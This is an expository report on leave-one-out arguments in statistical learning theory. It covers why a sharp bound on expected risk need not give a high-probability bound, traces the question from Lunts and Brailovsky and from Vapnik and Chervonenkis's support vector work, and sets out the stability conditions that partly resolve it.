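# Leave-one-out arguments and high-probability risk bounds: why a sharp bound on expected error can leave a heavy tail

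## Expected error, unlucky samples and the held-out point

A leave-one-out argument is a proof method in statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from examples predict new ones. The argument holds out one example from a sample, trains on the others, and tests the resulting rule on the held-out example. It repeats this for each example and counts the mistakes. If the count is small for every sample, then the learning procedure's error on new data, averaged over random training samples, is also small. The proof takes a few lines and assumes almost nothing about the procedure.

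A bound on expected error averages over samples, but anyone who trains a classifier has only one sample and would like some assurance that it is not an unlucky one. A procedure can do well on average and still fail badly on a few samples in a hundred. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that leave-one-out arguments leave this possibility open, but a counterexample showing that one famous prediction method can fail in this way came only in 2022. A general repair followed in 2023.

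### Samples, rules and risk

Suppose a species of seed germinates when the soil temperature lies between two unknown values. A botanist plants n seeds at various temperatures and labels each one 1 if it germinates and 0 if it does not. These n pairs of temperature and label are the *training sample*, S. We assume the pairs are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution P. A *learner* is any procedure that turns a training sample into a predictor, a function that assigns a label to every temperature.

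The *risk* of the trained predictor, R(S), is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from P. If some mistakes are worse than others, the risk is instead the average loss on a fresh pair. For a given S, the risk is a fixed number, which the botanist cannot compute without knowing P. But S is random, so R(S) is random too. Another batch of seeds would have given another predictor, with another risk. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, distinguishes R(S) from its mean over all samples of size n, written E R(S), though both are loosely called "the error". The mean depends only on the learner, the distribution and n.

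A class of rules represents the botanist's prior beliefs. Here it is the class of intervals, where each rule predicts 1 inside some interval of temperatures and 0 outside it. In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the class labels everything correctly. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption. For example, some seeds may be dead, so that no interval gets every label right. A learner's *excess risk* is its risk minus that of the best rule in the class. An *empirical risk minimizer* picks a rule in the class with the fewest errors on the training sample. An *improper* learner may output a predictor from outside the class, such as a union of two intervals, and its excess risk can be negative if the true pattern looks like that.

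The class contains infinitely many intervals, so counting rules can't measure how rich it is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* d (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can label two temperatures in all four ways: an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. They can't label three temperatures in every way, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. Intervals on a line therefore have d = 2.

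An *expected risk bound* is an upper limit on E R(S). A *high-probability bound* limits R(S) on all but a fraction δ of the training samples, where δ is the failure probability. Researchers often call the second kind a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct".

### Hiding each point in turn

Draw n+1 independent examples Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ from P, one more than the learner will train on. Write T for the whole list and T⁻ⁱ for the list without Zᵢ, the others staying in order. Let errᵢ be 1 if the predictor trained on T⁻ⁱ mislabels Zᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The *leave-one-out error* is the fraction of mistakes:

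LOO(T) = (err₁ + … + errₙ₊₁) / (n+1).

The identity behind every leave-one-out argument is

E LOO(T) = E R(S), where S is a training sample of n points.

The proof has four steps.

1. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so E LOO(T) is the average of the n+1 numbers E errᵢ. This holds even though the errᵢ depend on one another (any two of the training lists share n−1 points).
2. Fix i and hold T⁻ⁱ still. The predictor is now a fixed function, and Zᵢ, which is independent of T⁻ⁱ, is a fresh example for it. By the definition of risk, the chance of a mistake on Zᵢ is R(T⁻ⁱ).
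3. Let T⁻ⁱ vary again. It consists of n independent draws from P, exactly as S does, so the mean of R(T⁻ⁱ) is E R(S).
4. That value is the same for every i, and so is the average.

This also follows from *exchangeability*, the property that reordering the list does not change its distribution. Any of the n+1 points can therefore be moved to the end and serve as the test point, so a mistake on Zᵢ after training on the other n points is exactly as likely as a mistake on the last point after training on the first n.

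The proof also works for any loss between 0 and 1, not just losses that are either 0 or 1. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) applies it to a rescaled loss for predictors that may decline to answer. If the learner is randomized, one first averages over its randomness, as in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* (2022).

The identity becomes a bound as soon as someone can limit the leave-one-out mistakes. If a learner makes at most M of them on every sample of n+1 points, then E R(S) ≤ M/(n+1). In the seed example this is easy. Let the learner output the smallest interval that contains every temperature at which a seed germinated (and predict 0 everywhere if none did). In the realizable setting, hide one seed at a time:

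- A hidden seed that did not germinate lies outside the true interval. The learner's interval sits inside the true one, so the prediction is right.
- A hidden seed that germinated, with other germinated seeds on both sides of it, still falls inside the learner's interval. Right again.
- Only the coldest and the warmest of the germinated seeds can cause a mistake.

This gives at most two mistakes for any sample, so E R(S) ≤ 2/(n+1). With 99 seeds, the expected risk is at most 0.02. We did not need to know how the botanist chose the temperatures.

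The leave-one-out argument also does not require a learner that ignores the order of its examples. Removing Zᵢ leaves n independent draws in a definite order, so a learner whose output depends on order can still be trained on them. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) accordingly states the expected bound before assuming symmetry, meaning that shuffling the training sample leaves the predictor unchanged.

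Symmetry matters when we want more than an equality of means. Consider a learner that always predicts the label of its last training example. It makes one leave-one-out mistake on three examples with labels 0, 1, 1, in that order, but three mistakes if the same examples are ordered 1, 1, 0. A symmetric learner makes the same number of mistakes in any order, so its leave-one-out error is exactly the probability, given the n+1 points but not their order, of a mistake on whichever point comes last. Proofs about the tail of the risk rely on this conditional statement. For example, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) remove the points of a sample one by one in random order, using the leave-one-out bound at each step to limit the expected loss on the point about to be removed.

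Some leave-one-out rules use a different learner for each position in the list, so the identity bounds only the average risk of those n+1 learners. To fix this, Mathiasen and colleagues append the new point to the sample, shuffle, predict the new point's label, and average the predictions over all shuffles. The averaging makes the rule symmetric and, as *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also notes, does not raise its average leave-one-out error.

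### What a mean leaves open

Suppose one learner has risk 0.01 on every training sample. A second learner has risk 0.5, no better than a coin toss for two equally common labels, on 2% of samples and risk 0 on the rest. Both have mean risk 0.01, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The standard deviation of the first learner's risk is 0, while that of the second is √(0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01²) = √0.0049 = 0.07, seven times the mean.

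By the identity, the two learners also have the same mean leave-one-out error, so we cannot distinguish them from this mean alone. Which one is preferable depends on δ. If a guarantee on 95% of samples is enough, the second learner is better, since its risk on those samples is 0. If the guarantee must cover 99% of samples, the first learner is better, because the risk bound is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

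A mean does give some control of the tail, through *Markov's inequality*. Let the risk have mean m, and let t be any positive level. The risk is never negative, and on the samples where it reaches t it contributes at least t to the mean. Hence m ≥ t · P(R(S) ≥ t), or

P(R(S) ≥ t) ≤ m/t.

Setting t = m/δ shows that the risk exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. This guarantee is weak, but nobody can improve it knowing only the mean. With m = 0.01 and t = 0.5, the inequality allows a probability of at most 0.02, and the second learner has risk 0.5 with exactly that probability.

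Many learners do far better than Markov's inequality guarantees. If the smallest-interval learner from the earlier example has 99 seeds, with temperatures drawn uniformly from a range in which every seed germinates, its risk is the share of the range below the coldest seed or above the warmest. The mean risk is exactly 2/100, so the leave-one-out bound is as tight as it could be. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the risk exceeds 0.1 on at most 20% of samples. The true probability is 99 × 0.9⁹⁸ − 98 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00035, which is one sample in 2,800. This figure comes from a direct calculation for this learner and cannot be derived from the leave-one-out count alone.

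Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, set out what is at stake for a general class of VC dimension d. The algorithm in their title is a prediction method designed to make at most d leave-one-out mistakes on any realizable sample. Its expected risk is therefore at most d/(n+1), and Markov's inequality turns this into d/((n+1)δ) with probability at least 1−δ. The best high-probability rate that any learner can achieve in general is of the order

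d/n + log(1/δ)/n.

For d = 2 and n = 99, the Markov version gives 0.4 at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.01 it gives 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Over the same change in δ, the optimal expression without its constant factor goes from about 0.05 to about 0.07. Constants can matter at such a small n, so the useful comparison is how fast each bound grows as δ shrinks. Cutting δ by a factor of a hundred multiplies the Markov bound by a hundred but adds only log(100)/n, here less than 0.05, to the optimal expression. This report calls the Markov bound's growth in proportion to 1/δ a *Markov tail*.

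### Two kinds of variability

So far the concern has been how far R(S) strays from its mean as the training sample S changes. A practitioner can estimate R(S) by computing the leave-one-out error of the actual sample, training n times on n−1 points. The gap between this estimate and R(S) on the same sample is a second kind of variability, which is easy to confuse with the first. Either can be large while the other is small.

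The leave-one-out estimate can be far from the true risk even when the risk has zero spread across samples. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs, and the learner predicts 1 everywhere if the sum of the training labels is odd and 0 everywhere if it is even. Every predictor has risk 0.5 here, so the spread is zero. If the full sum is even, the sum without example i is odd exactly when the label of example i is 1, so all n leave-one-out predictions are right and the estimate is 0. If the full sum is odd, all n predictions are wrong and the estimate is 1. The estimate averages 0.5 over samples, as the identity requires, but it differs from the true risk by 0.5 on every sample.

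For the reverse case, let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1 and let every true label be 0. If the average of the training inputs is in the top 2% of its distribution for that sample size, the learner returns a predictor that outputs 1 on all inputs below one half. Otherwise, the predictor outputs 0 everywhere. This artificial rule has the same risks as the second learner above: 0.5 on 2% of samples and 0 on the rest. When n is large, dropping one point hardly moves the average, so apart from borderline cases the bad samples stay bad when a point is missing. The leave-one-out error on them is then close to one half, which matches their true risk, so it warns the practitioner of a bad sample even though the risk varies widely between samples.

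Lei splits the difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the risk R(S) into four steps, and the two examples have large gaps at different steps. The first step goes from the estimate to the average risk of the n predictors trained on n−1 points, the second to the mean risk at size n−1, the third to the mean risk at size n, and the fourth to R(S). In the coin-flip example, only the first gap is large. In the other example, the estimate and the risk are both far from the mean risk on a bad sample, by about the same amount and in the same direction, so the errors cancel.

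The simplest form of data splitting sets aside m examples for testing and trains on the rest. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) writes the variance of the resulting error estimate as the sum of two terms. The first is the noise from testing a given predictor on only m points, which shrinks like 1/m. The second is the variance of the trained predictor's risk, which more test points do not reduce. With m = 100, the learner with constant risk 0.01 has a first term of about 0.0001 and a second term of 0. For the learner with risk 0.5 on 2% of samples, the terms are 0.00005 and 0.0049, so almost all of the variance comes from which training sample was drawn.

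### An estimate and a step in a proof

Leave-one-out was first used to estimate the error rate of prediction rules. Arlot and Celisse trace early versions to the 1960s and credit Stone, Allen and Geisser with introducing it independently in the mid-1970s. With n data points, the estimate requires training n times, each time on n−1 points. Its mean is the expected risk at sample size n−1, slightly off the size of interest, and the open question is how close the estimate comes to the true risk on the sample at hand.

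The extra point Zₙ₊₁ and the n+1 rounds of training in a leave-one-out argument are hypothetical, so nothing is computed from data. The argument needs a provable bound on the mistakes that holds for every sample, as with the two outermost seeds. One can also design the learning rule to make this bound small. *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (Gao and Qian, 2026) takes this approach, using the held-out losses as the design criterion.

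Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, separate the geometric and probabilistic steps of the argument for the hard-margin support vector machine. This classifier gives each point a score whose sign is the predicted label. It chooses the scoring function f of smallest norm (a measure of its size) that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Raginsky and Recht first prove, without using probability, that the leave-one-out error is at most r²‖f‖²/n on any n points of length at most r that such a function can separate, where ‖f‖ is the norm of the function trained on all n points. They then assume that the points are drawn independently. If some function of norm at most B separates all the data in this way, averaging over the draws shows that the expected risk after training on n−1 points is at most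 r²B²/n, which matches the best possible order. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved the result in much the same way in a 1974 book, where they also asked whether a small leave-one-out error keeps the risk small with high probability.

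## The first warnings, 1967 to 1974

Vapnik and Chervonenkis were responding to a warning from seven years earlier. In 1967 Alexander Lunts and Victor Brailovsky published "Evaluation of attributes obtained in statistical decision rules", which some later authors regard as the earliest theoretical analysis of a leave-one-out argument in classification. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, Lunts and Brailovsky noticed that the method gives sharp bounds on expected risk but does not automatically give a small variance or a high-probability bound. They connected the variance to the learner's *stability*, meaning how little its output changes when the training sample changes slightly. They also gave an example in which the leave-one-out error is small but the risk can vary widely from sample to sample.

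Many papers instead cite Luntz and Brailovsky (1969), *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition*. The two titles could be translations of the same Russian title, so this may be the same article under another date.

At about the same time, Lachenbruch and Mickey (1968) deleted one observation at a time to estimate misclassification error in discriminant analysis, as Gao and Qian recount. Discriminant analysis separates groups using estimates of their means and spreads. A fitted rule tends to make fewer errors on the data used to fit it than on new data, and testing each observation on a rule fitted without it removes that advantage. The procedure had no settled name. Chervonenkis later called it the jackknife, while the 1982 book reprinted as Vapnik (2006), *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, has sections on "moving-control estimators",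 a literal translation of the Russian term.

### A good average with an unknown spread

Statisticians call the leave-one-out estimate *almost unbiased* because training on one fewer example usually shifts its mean only slightly. In the seed example, with uniform temperatures and every seed germinating, the leave-one-out error on 99 seeds averages 2/99, or about 0.0202, while the expected risk is 0.0200.

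The variance is harder to control. Suppose a symmetric learner errs on each hidden example with probability q, and let c be the covariance between its errors on two different hidden examples. Then the leave-one-out error on n examples has variance

q(1−q)/n + (1 − 1/n)·c.

The first term is the noise of n independent trials and vanishes as n grows, but the second term may not. With q = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.03 if c = 0 and about 0.10 if c = 0.01. If c stays at 0.01 as n grows, the standard deviation never falls below 0.1.

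A short calculation in modern terms shows how c depends on the learner's sensitivity. The predictors tested on Z₁ and Z₂ share n−2 training examples, and each has one more. Suppose the probability is at most β that adding one example to those n−2 changes whether the learner is right on a fresh point. Then replacing both predictors with the single predictor trained on the n−2 shared examples changes the covariance by at most 4β. Given the shared examples, this predictor's errors on Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, and each occurs with probability equal to its risk. Their unconditional covariance is therefore the variance of the risk at sample size n−2, so c lies within 4β of that variance.

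So when a learner has a small β, its leave-one-out error can be steady across large samples only if its risk is nearly steady too. The calculation does not show this when β is large.

Even a well-behaved learner can show a mild form of what Lunts and Brailovsky described. In the same seed example, the smallest-interval learner makes exactly two leave-one-out mistakes on every sample, so its leave-one-out error is always 2/99, or about 0.0202. The botanist would therefore compute the same estimate from a lucky batch of seeds as from an unlucky one, even though the risk varies with a standard deviation of about 0.014. This is harmless here because the risk has a light tail, but we know that from the distribution of the risk, not from the leave-one-out error.

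### Only support vectors can be missed

In Moscow, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had been working since the early 1960s on a classifier they called the *generalized portrait*, the forerunner of the support vector machine. Each example has a vector x with p coordinates and a label y of +1 or −1. The score of x is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, with no offset term, so the boundary passes through the origin. As in the hard-margin machine described earlier, w is the shortest weight vector that satisfies y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example. The training example closest to the boundary lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from it, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. The examples with y⟨w, x⟩ exactly equal to 1, which sit on the edge of the margin, are the *support vectors*.

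For several years they could justify this method only under the awkward restriction that the inputs came from a finite set, such as binary vectors. *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, a memoir written for colleagues in 2004 (Chervonenkis, 2015), describes their first guarantee, which came from counting the candidate rules. If there are N candidate rules and one of them is correct, the probability that some rule with risk above ε makes no error on n examples is at most N(1−ε)ⁿ. They needed the restriction because this bound requires N to be finite.

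Chervonenkis found a way around the problem in June 1966. He added one more example to the training sample, computed w from all n+1, and then removed an example that was not a support vector. The shortest vector stays the same. If a shorter vector satisfied the remaining conditions, moving w slightly towards it would shorten w and still satisfy the removed condition, because w satisfied that condition strictly. But w was already the shortest vector that met all the conditions, so no such vector exists. The learner therefore returns the same w without the removed example, and w classifies that example correctly.

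Only support vectors can cause leave-one-out mistakes. If s is their number in a sample of n+1, the identity between expected leave-one-out error and expected risk gives

E R(S) ≤ E s/(n+1).

The dimension p gives another limit. The vector w is a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. If more than p examples lie on the edge of the margin, the same w can be built without some of them. In his chapter of *Empirical Inference* (edited by Schölkopf, Luo and Vovk, 2013), Chervonenkis calls a support vector "informative" if w cannot be built this way without it. Removing any other support vector leaves w unchanged, and at most p are informative. Hence E R(S) ≤ p/(n+1), with no assumption that the inputs come from a finite set.

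Chervonenkis recalls that Vapnik advised against publishing the result because it was too simple and it was embarrassing to have overlooked it. The result first appeared in their 1974 book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*.

The new bound was far smaller than the old one, but it limited only the expected risk, while the old one limited the risk on most samples. For binary vectors with p = 100 coordinates, Chervonenkis's count gives N ≤ 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the counting argument needs about 66,000 examples to keep the risk at or below 0.1 with high probability. The leave-one-out argument needs only 999 to bring the *expected* risk down to 0.1. To keep the risk itself at or below 0.1 on 95% of samples, the leave-one-out bound, combined with Markov's inequality, needs about 20,000 examples, still fewer than the counting argument. For 99.9% of samples it needs a million, while the counting argument still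 needs about 66,000, because δ enters it only through a logarithm.

### The margin version

When p is larger than the sample size, p/(n+1) exceeds 1 and is useless as a bound, but the number of support vectors may still be small. Vapnik (1999) mentions in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that they made up 3% to 5% of the training vectors in his experiments. If that were the expected share, the expected risk would be at most about 0.05, whatever the dimension.

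A third limit uses the width of the margin. Let r be the length of the longest example and γ = 1/‖w‖ the margin on the whole sample. For this classifier, Raginsky and Recht proved their fixed-sample inequality, which limits the number of leave-one-out mistakes to (r/γ)². One proof uses two standard facts about the shortest vector. First, w = Σ αⱼyⱼxⱼ, where the coefficients αⱼ are nonnegative and are zero except at support vectors. Second, the coefficients add up to ‖w‖². The proof then only has to show that each mistake requires a coefficient of at least 1/r².

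Let v be the vector learned without example i, and suppose v misclassifies that example, so that a = yᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ ≤ 0.

- The vector w scores at least 1 on example i, so yᵢ⟨w − v, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 − a. Since xᵢ has length at most r, it follows that ‖w − v‖ ≥ (1 − a)/r.
- Write ‖w − v‖² = ⟨w, w − v⟩ − ⟨v, w − v⟩. The last product is not negative, because v is the shortest vector that satisfies the conditions without example i, and w satisfies those conditions too.
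- Substituting the formula for w turns ⟨w, w − v⟩ into the sum of the terms αⱼ(1 − yⱼ⟨v, xⱼ⟩). For every j other than i, v scores at least 1 on example j, so the term is zero or negative. This leaves ‖w − v‖² ≤ αᵢ(1 − a).

Together these give (1 − a)²/r² ≤ αᵢ(1 − a), so αᵢ ≥ (1 − a)/r² ≥ 1/r². With M mistakes, the coefficients sum to at least M/r². Their sum is ‖w‖², so M ≤ r²‖w‖² = (r/γ)².

Suppose the examples have length at most 1 and every sample of 1,000 has a margin of at least 0.2. Then there are at most 25 leave-one-out mistakes, however many coordinates the vectors have, and the expected risk after training on 999 examples is at most 0.025. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had known of a similar ratio since 1963, when they heard of Novikoff's theorem, which limits the total number of errors a perceptron (an early linear classifier) makes while cycling through its training sequence. The limit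 is D²/ρ², where D is the diameter of the set of points and ρ is the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes.

Vapnik combines the three limits in one theorem, which states that the expected risk is at most the expectation of the smallest of s/n, r²‖w‖²/n and p/n. He divides by n where Chervonenkis divides by n+1, which hardly matters for large samples.

The original generalized portrait had an adjustable constant k. One class had to score at least 1 and the other at most k, and k = −1 gives the symmetric version above. In the volume edited by Schölkopf and colleagues, Chervonenkis suggests trying different values of k and choosing the one with the fewest support vectors. That may well produce a better classifier, but the smallest count no longer limits the leave-one-out mistakes of the whole procedure, because removing an example that is not a support vector for the chosen k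 can still lower the count for some other k enough that the procedure switches to a different portrait.

All these limits concern the mean. If the expected risk is 0.025, Markov's inequality still allows a risk of 0.25 on one sample in ten. It took more than four decades to prove a sharp high-probability bound for this separator. In the same chapter, Chervonenkis called the leave-one-out estimate unbiased and said he was "not aware of a good theoretical evaluation of its variance".

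### What the 1974 question asks

High-probability bounds were already within reach in 1966, and Chervonenkis describes how the leave-one-out argument led to one almost at once. The new argument replaces the single test point with a test sample as large as the training sample. Drawing n training points and then n test points is equivalent to drawing 2n points and splitting them at random. Once the 2n points are fixed, the class can label them in only finitely many ways, so the earlier counting argument works again. This led to the growth function, which counts those labelings, and later to the VC dimension.

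For empirical risk minimizers in the realizable setting, the standard bound of this type, as Aden-Ali and colleagues give it, is of order

(d/n)·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)/n.

This bound has the good dependence on δ that a leave-one-out bound lacks, but it has an extra factor of log(n/d) and depends on the dimension of the class. It gives no useful guarantee for a maximum-margin separator with 25 support vectors in a space of a million dimensions. So it was natural to ask whether the small leave-one-out error of such a classifier could itself guarantee a small risk on nearly every sample. In Chapter VI, Section 7 of their book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked whether this holds for most practically interesting classification algorithms.

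Aden-Ali and colleagues do not separate two possible meanings of the question. In the *sample-by-sample reading*, a practitioner computes the leave-one-out error on one sample, finds that it is small, and asks whether the predictor trained on that sample is therefore unlikely to have large risk. In the *every-sample reading*, a theorist has proved that the leave-one-out error is small on every possible sample and asks whether the risk then has a light tail.

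Under the every-sample reading, if the learner makes at most M leave-one-out mistakes on any n+1 examples, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a risk of 0.5 or more to 2M/(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows. It remains open whether the bound worsens in proportion to 1/δ or only to log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. The sample-by-sample reading gives no such guarantee, because a small leave-one-out error on one sample does not limit the mean risk.

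The parity learner from the coin-flip example, a modern illustration that does not come from Lunts and Brailovsky, shows that a learner's leave-one-out error can be far from its risk on every sample. The learner predicts the parity of its training labels. Its risk is always 0.5, but its leave-one-out error is 0 on half of all samples and 1 on the other half. The standard deviation of the leave-one-out error is therefore 0.5 at every sample size, so the estimate is no more reliable with ten million examples than with ten. The error rate over 100 independent trials with the same error probability would have a standard deviation of 0.05.

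The example also works in the realizable setting, so the high risk does not depend on the labels being unpredictable. Let each input include a fair random bit, and let the true label equal that bit. A rule that outputs the bit is always right. The parity learner ignores the bit, so its risk is still 0.5 and its leave-one-out error is still 0 on half of all samples.

Leaving out two examples at a time exposes the problem. Suppose the sum of all the labels is even, and hide two examples with labels u and v. The remaining labels have the parity of u + v, so the prediction for the first hidden example is right only if v = 0. Averaged over all pairs, the error is exactly the share of 1s among the labels, which is close to one half in a large sample. (If the sum is odd, it is the share of 0s.)

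The parity learner's risk never changes, but a small modification makes it vary, as it does in the kind of example that Lunts and Brailovsky gave. Every true label is now 0, and each input again carries a fair random bit. The learner adds up the bits in its training sample. If the sum is even, it predicts 0 everywhere and has risk 0. If the sum is odd, it predicts 1 on inputs whose bit is 1 and 0 on the rest, and has risk 0.5.

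When a sample has an odd sum, hiding an example with bit 1 leaves an even sum, so the learner correctly predicts 0. Hiding an example with bit 0 leaves an odd sum, but the learner still predicts 0 when the bit is 0. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0, while the risk is 0.5. When the sum is even, the learner makes a mistake on every hidden example with bit 1, so the leave-one-out error is about 0.5 while the risk is 0. Both quantities average 0.25, but on individual samples the estimate is off by about 0.5.

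Neither learner is a counterexample under the every-sample reading, because each has a large leave-one-out error on about half of its samples. A counterexample under that reading would have to make few mistakes on every list of n+1 points and still do very badly on some training samples. Such a learner is much harder to construct. Each bad training sample produces a mistake on many of the lists that extend it by one point, so the bad samples must be spread out enough that no single list has many of these mistakes. Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed such a learner in 2022. It is also a counterexample under the sample-by-sample reading, since its leave-one-out error is small on every sample, including the bad ones.

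Vapnik and Chervonenkis had asked about *practically interesting* algorithms, and nobody would classify by the parity of the training labels. A contrived learner can show that the answer is no for some algorithms, but a useful positive answer needs a condition that excludes such learners and keeps the ones people use. Both parity learners are extremely sensitive to their samples, since adding one example with a label or bit of 1 changes the predictor. Lunts and Brailovsky had already identified that sensitivity as the cause of the problem.

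## Stability as the missing condition, 1978 to the 2020s

Lunts and Brailovsky had traced the unreliability of leave-one-out to the learner's sensitivity to its sample. A theorem based on that explanation must specify how much sensitivity is too much. To find that limit, one expands the mean squared gap between the leave-one-out error and the risk and checks which terms fail to shrink as the sample grows.

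### Single points and pairs

Let S be a sample of n examples and S⁻ⁱ the same sample without Zᵢ. Write ℓ(S, z) for the loss on example z of the predictor trained on S, and suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. The gap LOO(S) − R(S) has two parts. One is the average over i of

Dᵢ = ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, Zᵢ) − R(S⁻ⁱ),

which compares each held-out loss with the risk of the predictor that incurred it. The other is the average of R(S⁻ⁱ) − R(S), the change in risk from training on one example fewer. The mean square of the first part is

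(1/n²) Σᵢ E Dᵢ² + (1/n²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ E DᵢDⱼ.

Each of the n single-point terms is at most 1/4, the largest variance a number between 0 and 1 can have, so together they contribute at most 1/(4n). But the n(n−1) pair terms, like the covariance in the earlier variance formula, need not shrink as n grows. For the parity learner on fair coin flips, the Dᵢ are either all +1/2 or all −1/2, so every pair term is 1/4.

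Stability makes the pair terms small, and the reason takes three steps.

1. Given S⁻ⁱ, the point Zᵢ is a fresh example, so Dᵢ has mean zero. Multiplying Dᵢ by anything that does not involve Zᵢ still gives mean zero.
2. Dⱼ involves Zᵢ only because Zᵢ is one of its training examples. Let Dⱼ′ be the same quantity with Zᵢ dropped from the training as well. Then E DᵢDⱼ′ = 0, and in the same way E Dᵢ′Dⱼ = 0 and E Dᵢ′Dⱼ′ = 0.
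3. Subtracting these zeros leaves E DᵢDⱼ = E (Dᵢ − Dᵢ′)(Dⱼ − Dⱼ′).

Both factors now measure the effect of a single deletion on the loss at a fresh example. Suppose the mean square of that effect is at most s², at sample sizes n and n−1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no pair term exceeds s². The change in risk also has mean square at most s². Putting the two parts together with (a+b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives

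E (LOO(S) − R(S))² ≤ 1/(2n) + 4s².

Feldman and Vondrák (2018) used this kind of cancellation for the training error in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) later gave a very short version of it in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, but the idea is much older than either paper.

### Stability on average

Rogers and Wagner showed in 1978 that a classifier's expected sensitivity to single examples limits the variance of its leave-one-out error. Their case was the k-nearest-neighbor rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training points. A year later Devroye and Wagner introduced the condition now called *hypothesis stability* and derived finite-sample guarantees from it. A learner has hypothesis stability β if deleting one training example changes the loss on a fresh example by at most β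 on average:

E |ℓ(S, Z) − ℓ(S⁻ⁱ, Z)| ≤ β.

With 0–1 loss, β is the probability that the deletion changes whether the learner's prediction is correct, the same quantity that controlled the covariance between leave-one-out errors. The loss changes by at most 1 in either direction, so the square of the change is no larger than its absolute value. Therefore s² ≤ β, and the mean squared gap is at most 1/(2n) + 4β.

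For nearest neighbors, β is easy to find. Deleting a training point can affect the vote at a fresh point only if the deleted point was among its k nearest. By exchangeability, this has probability k/n if ties are broken at random, whatever the data distribution and input dimension. With n = 10,000 and k = 1, the mean squared gap is at most about 0.00045, so the root-mean-square gap is at most about 0.021. The training error would not help here. Cornec (2018) points out in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors* that one-nearest-neighbor has zero training error whatever its risk, because each training point is its own nearest neighbor.

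A bound on the mean square gives a tail bound through Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to the squared gap. With probability at least 1−δ,

|LOO(S) − R(S)| ≤ √((1/(2n) + 4β)/δ).

The bound on the gap grows like 1/√δ, where δ is the failure probability. For one-nearest-neighbor with 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.09 at δ = 0.05, 0.67 at δ = 0.001, and more than 1 at δ = 0.0001.

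This partly answers the 1974 question. Take the botanist's smallest-interval learner with 99 seeds, uniform temperatures and every seed germinating. A deletion matters only if it removes the coldest or warmest seed, and then it exposes about a hundredth of the range, so β is about (2/99) × (1/100) = 0.0002. We can also replace the 1/4 in the single-point terms with the expected risk, which is only about 0.02. The mean squared gap is then at most 0.0012, so its square root is at most 0.035. The true root is about 0.014. Chebyshev's inequality puts the risk below 0.18 on 95% of samples, compared with 0.4 from applying Markov's inequality to the risk. At 99% the two bounds are 0.37 and 2. Hypothesis stability has improved the tail from 1/δ to 1/√δ, which is still far from log(1/δ).

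### Error stability and sanity checks

In 1999, Kearns and Ron used a weaker condition, *error stability*, which requires only that R(S) and R(S⁻ⁱ) be close. The two predictors may disagree on many inputs, as long as their mistakes balance out. Cornec compares the stability conditions by measuring the distance between two predictors' losses in three ways: the difference of their means, the mean of their absolute difference, and the largest difference at any point. Each is at most as large as the next.

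Error stability alone is too weak to make the leave-one-out error a reliable estimate of risk. The parity learner is perfectly error-stable, because its risk never changes, but its leave-one-out error is still useless as an estimate of that risk. Kearns and Ron therefore also used VC theory.

- The leave-one-out error of such a learner is never below its training error. Let h be the rule chosen on the full sample and hᵢ the rule chosen without Zᵢ. On the other n−1 points hᵢ makes no more mistakes than h, and on all n points it makes no fewer. So if h is wrong on Zᵢ, hᵢ must be wrong there too.
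- By VC theory, the training error is rarely below the risk by more than some ε of order √(d log n / n). Hence LOO(S) − R(S) + ε is rarely negative.
- The mean of LOO(S) is the expected risk at size n−1, which error stability keeps close to the expected risk at size n. So LOO(S) − R(S) + ε has a small mean.

Markov's inequality applies to an essentially nonnegative quantity with a small mean and gives a bound with a factor of 1/δ. The argument fails at its first step for the parity learner, because on half of all samples the learner's leave-one-out error is 0 while its training error is near one half.

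People call such results *sanity-check bounds*. They show that leave-one-out is not much worse than the training error as an estimate of risk. VC theory already gives a guarantee for the training error, and people who use leave-one-out presumably hope for a better estimate.

### Uniform stability and exponential tails

Bousquet and Elisseeff went the other way in 2002 and asked for much more. A learner is *uniformly stable* with parameter γ (no longer a margin, as it was for support vector machines) if changing one training example never changes the loss at any point by more than γ:

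|ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S′, z)| ≤ γ for every z and every two samples S, S′ that differ in one example.

The definition takes the worst case over samples, replacements and test points, so it involves no probability. Some versions delete the example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion, so γ under replacement is at most twice γ under deletion.

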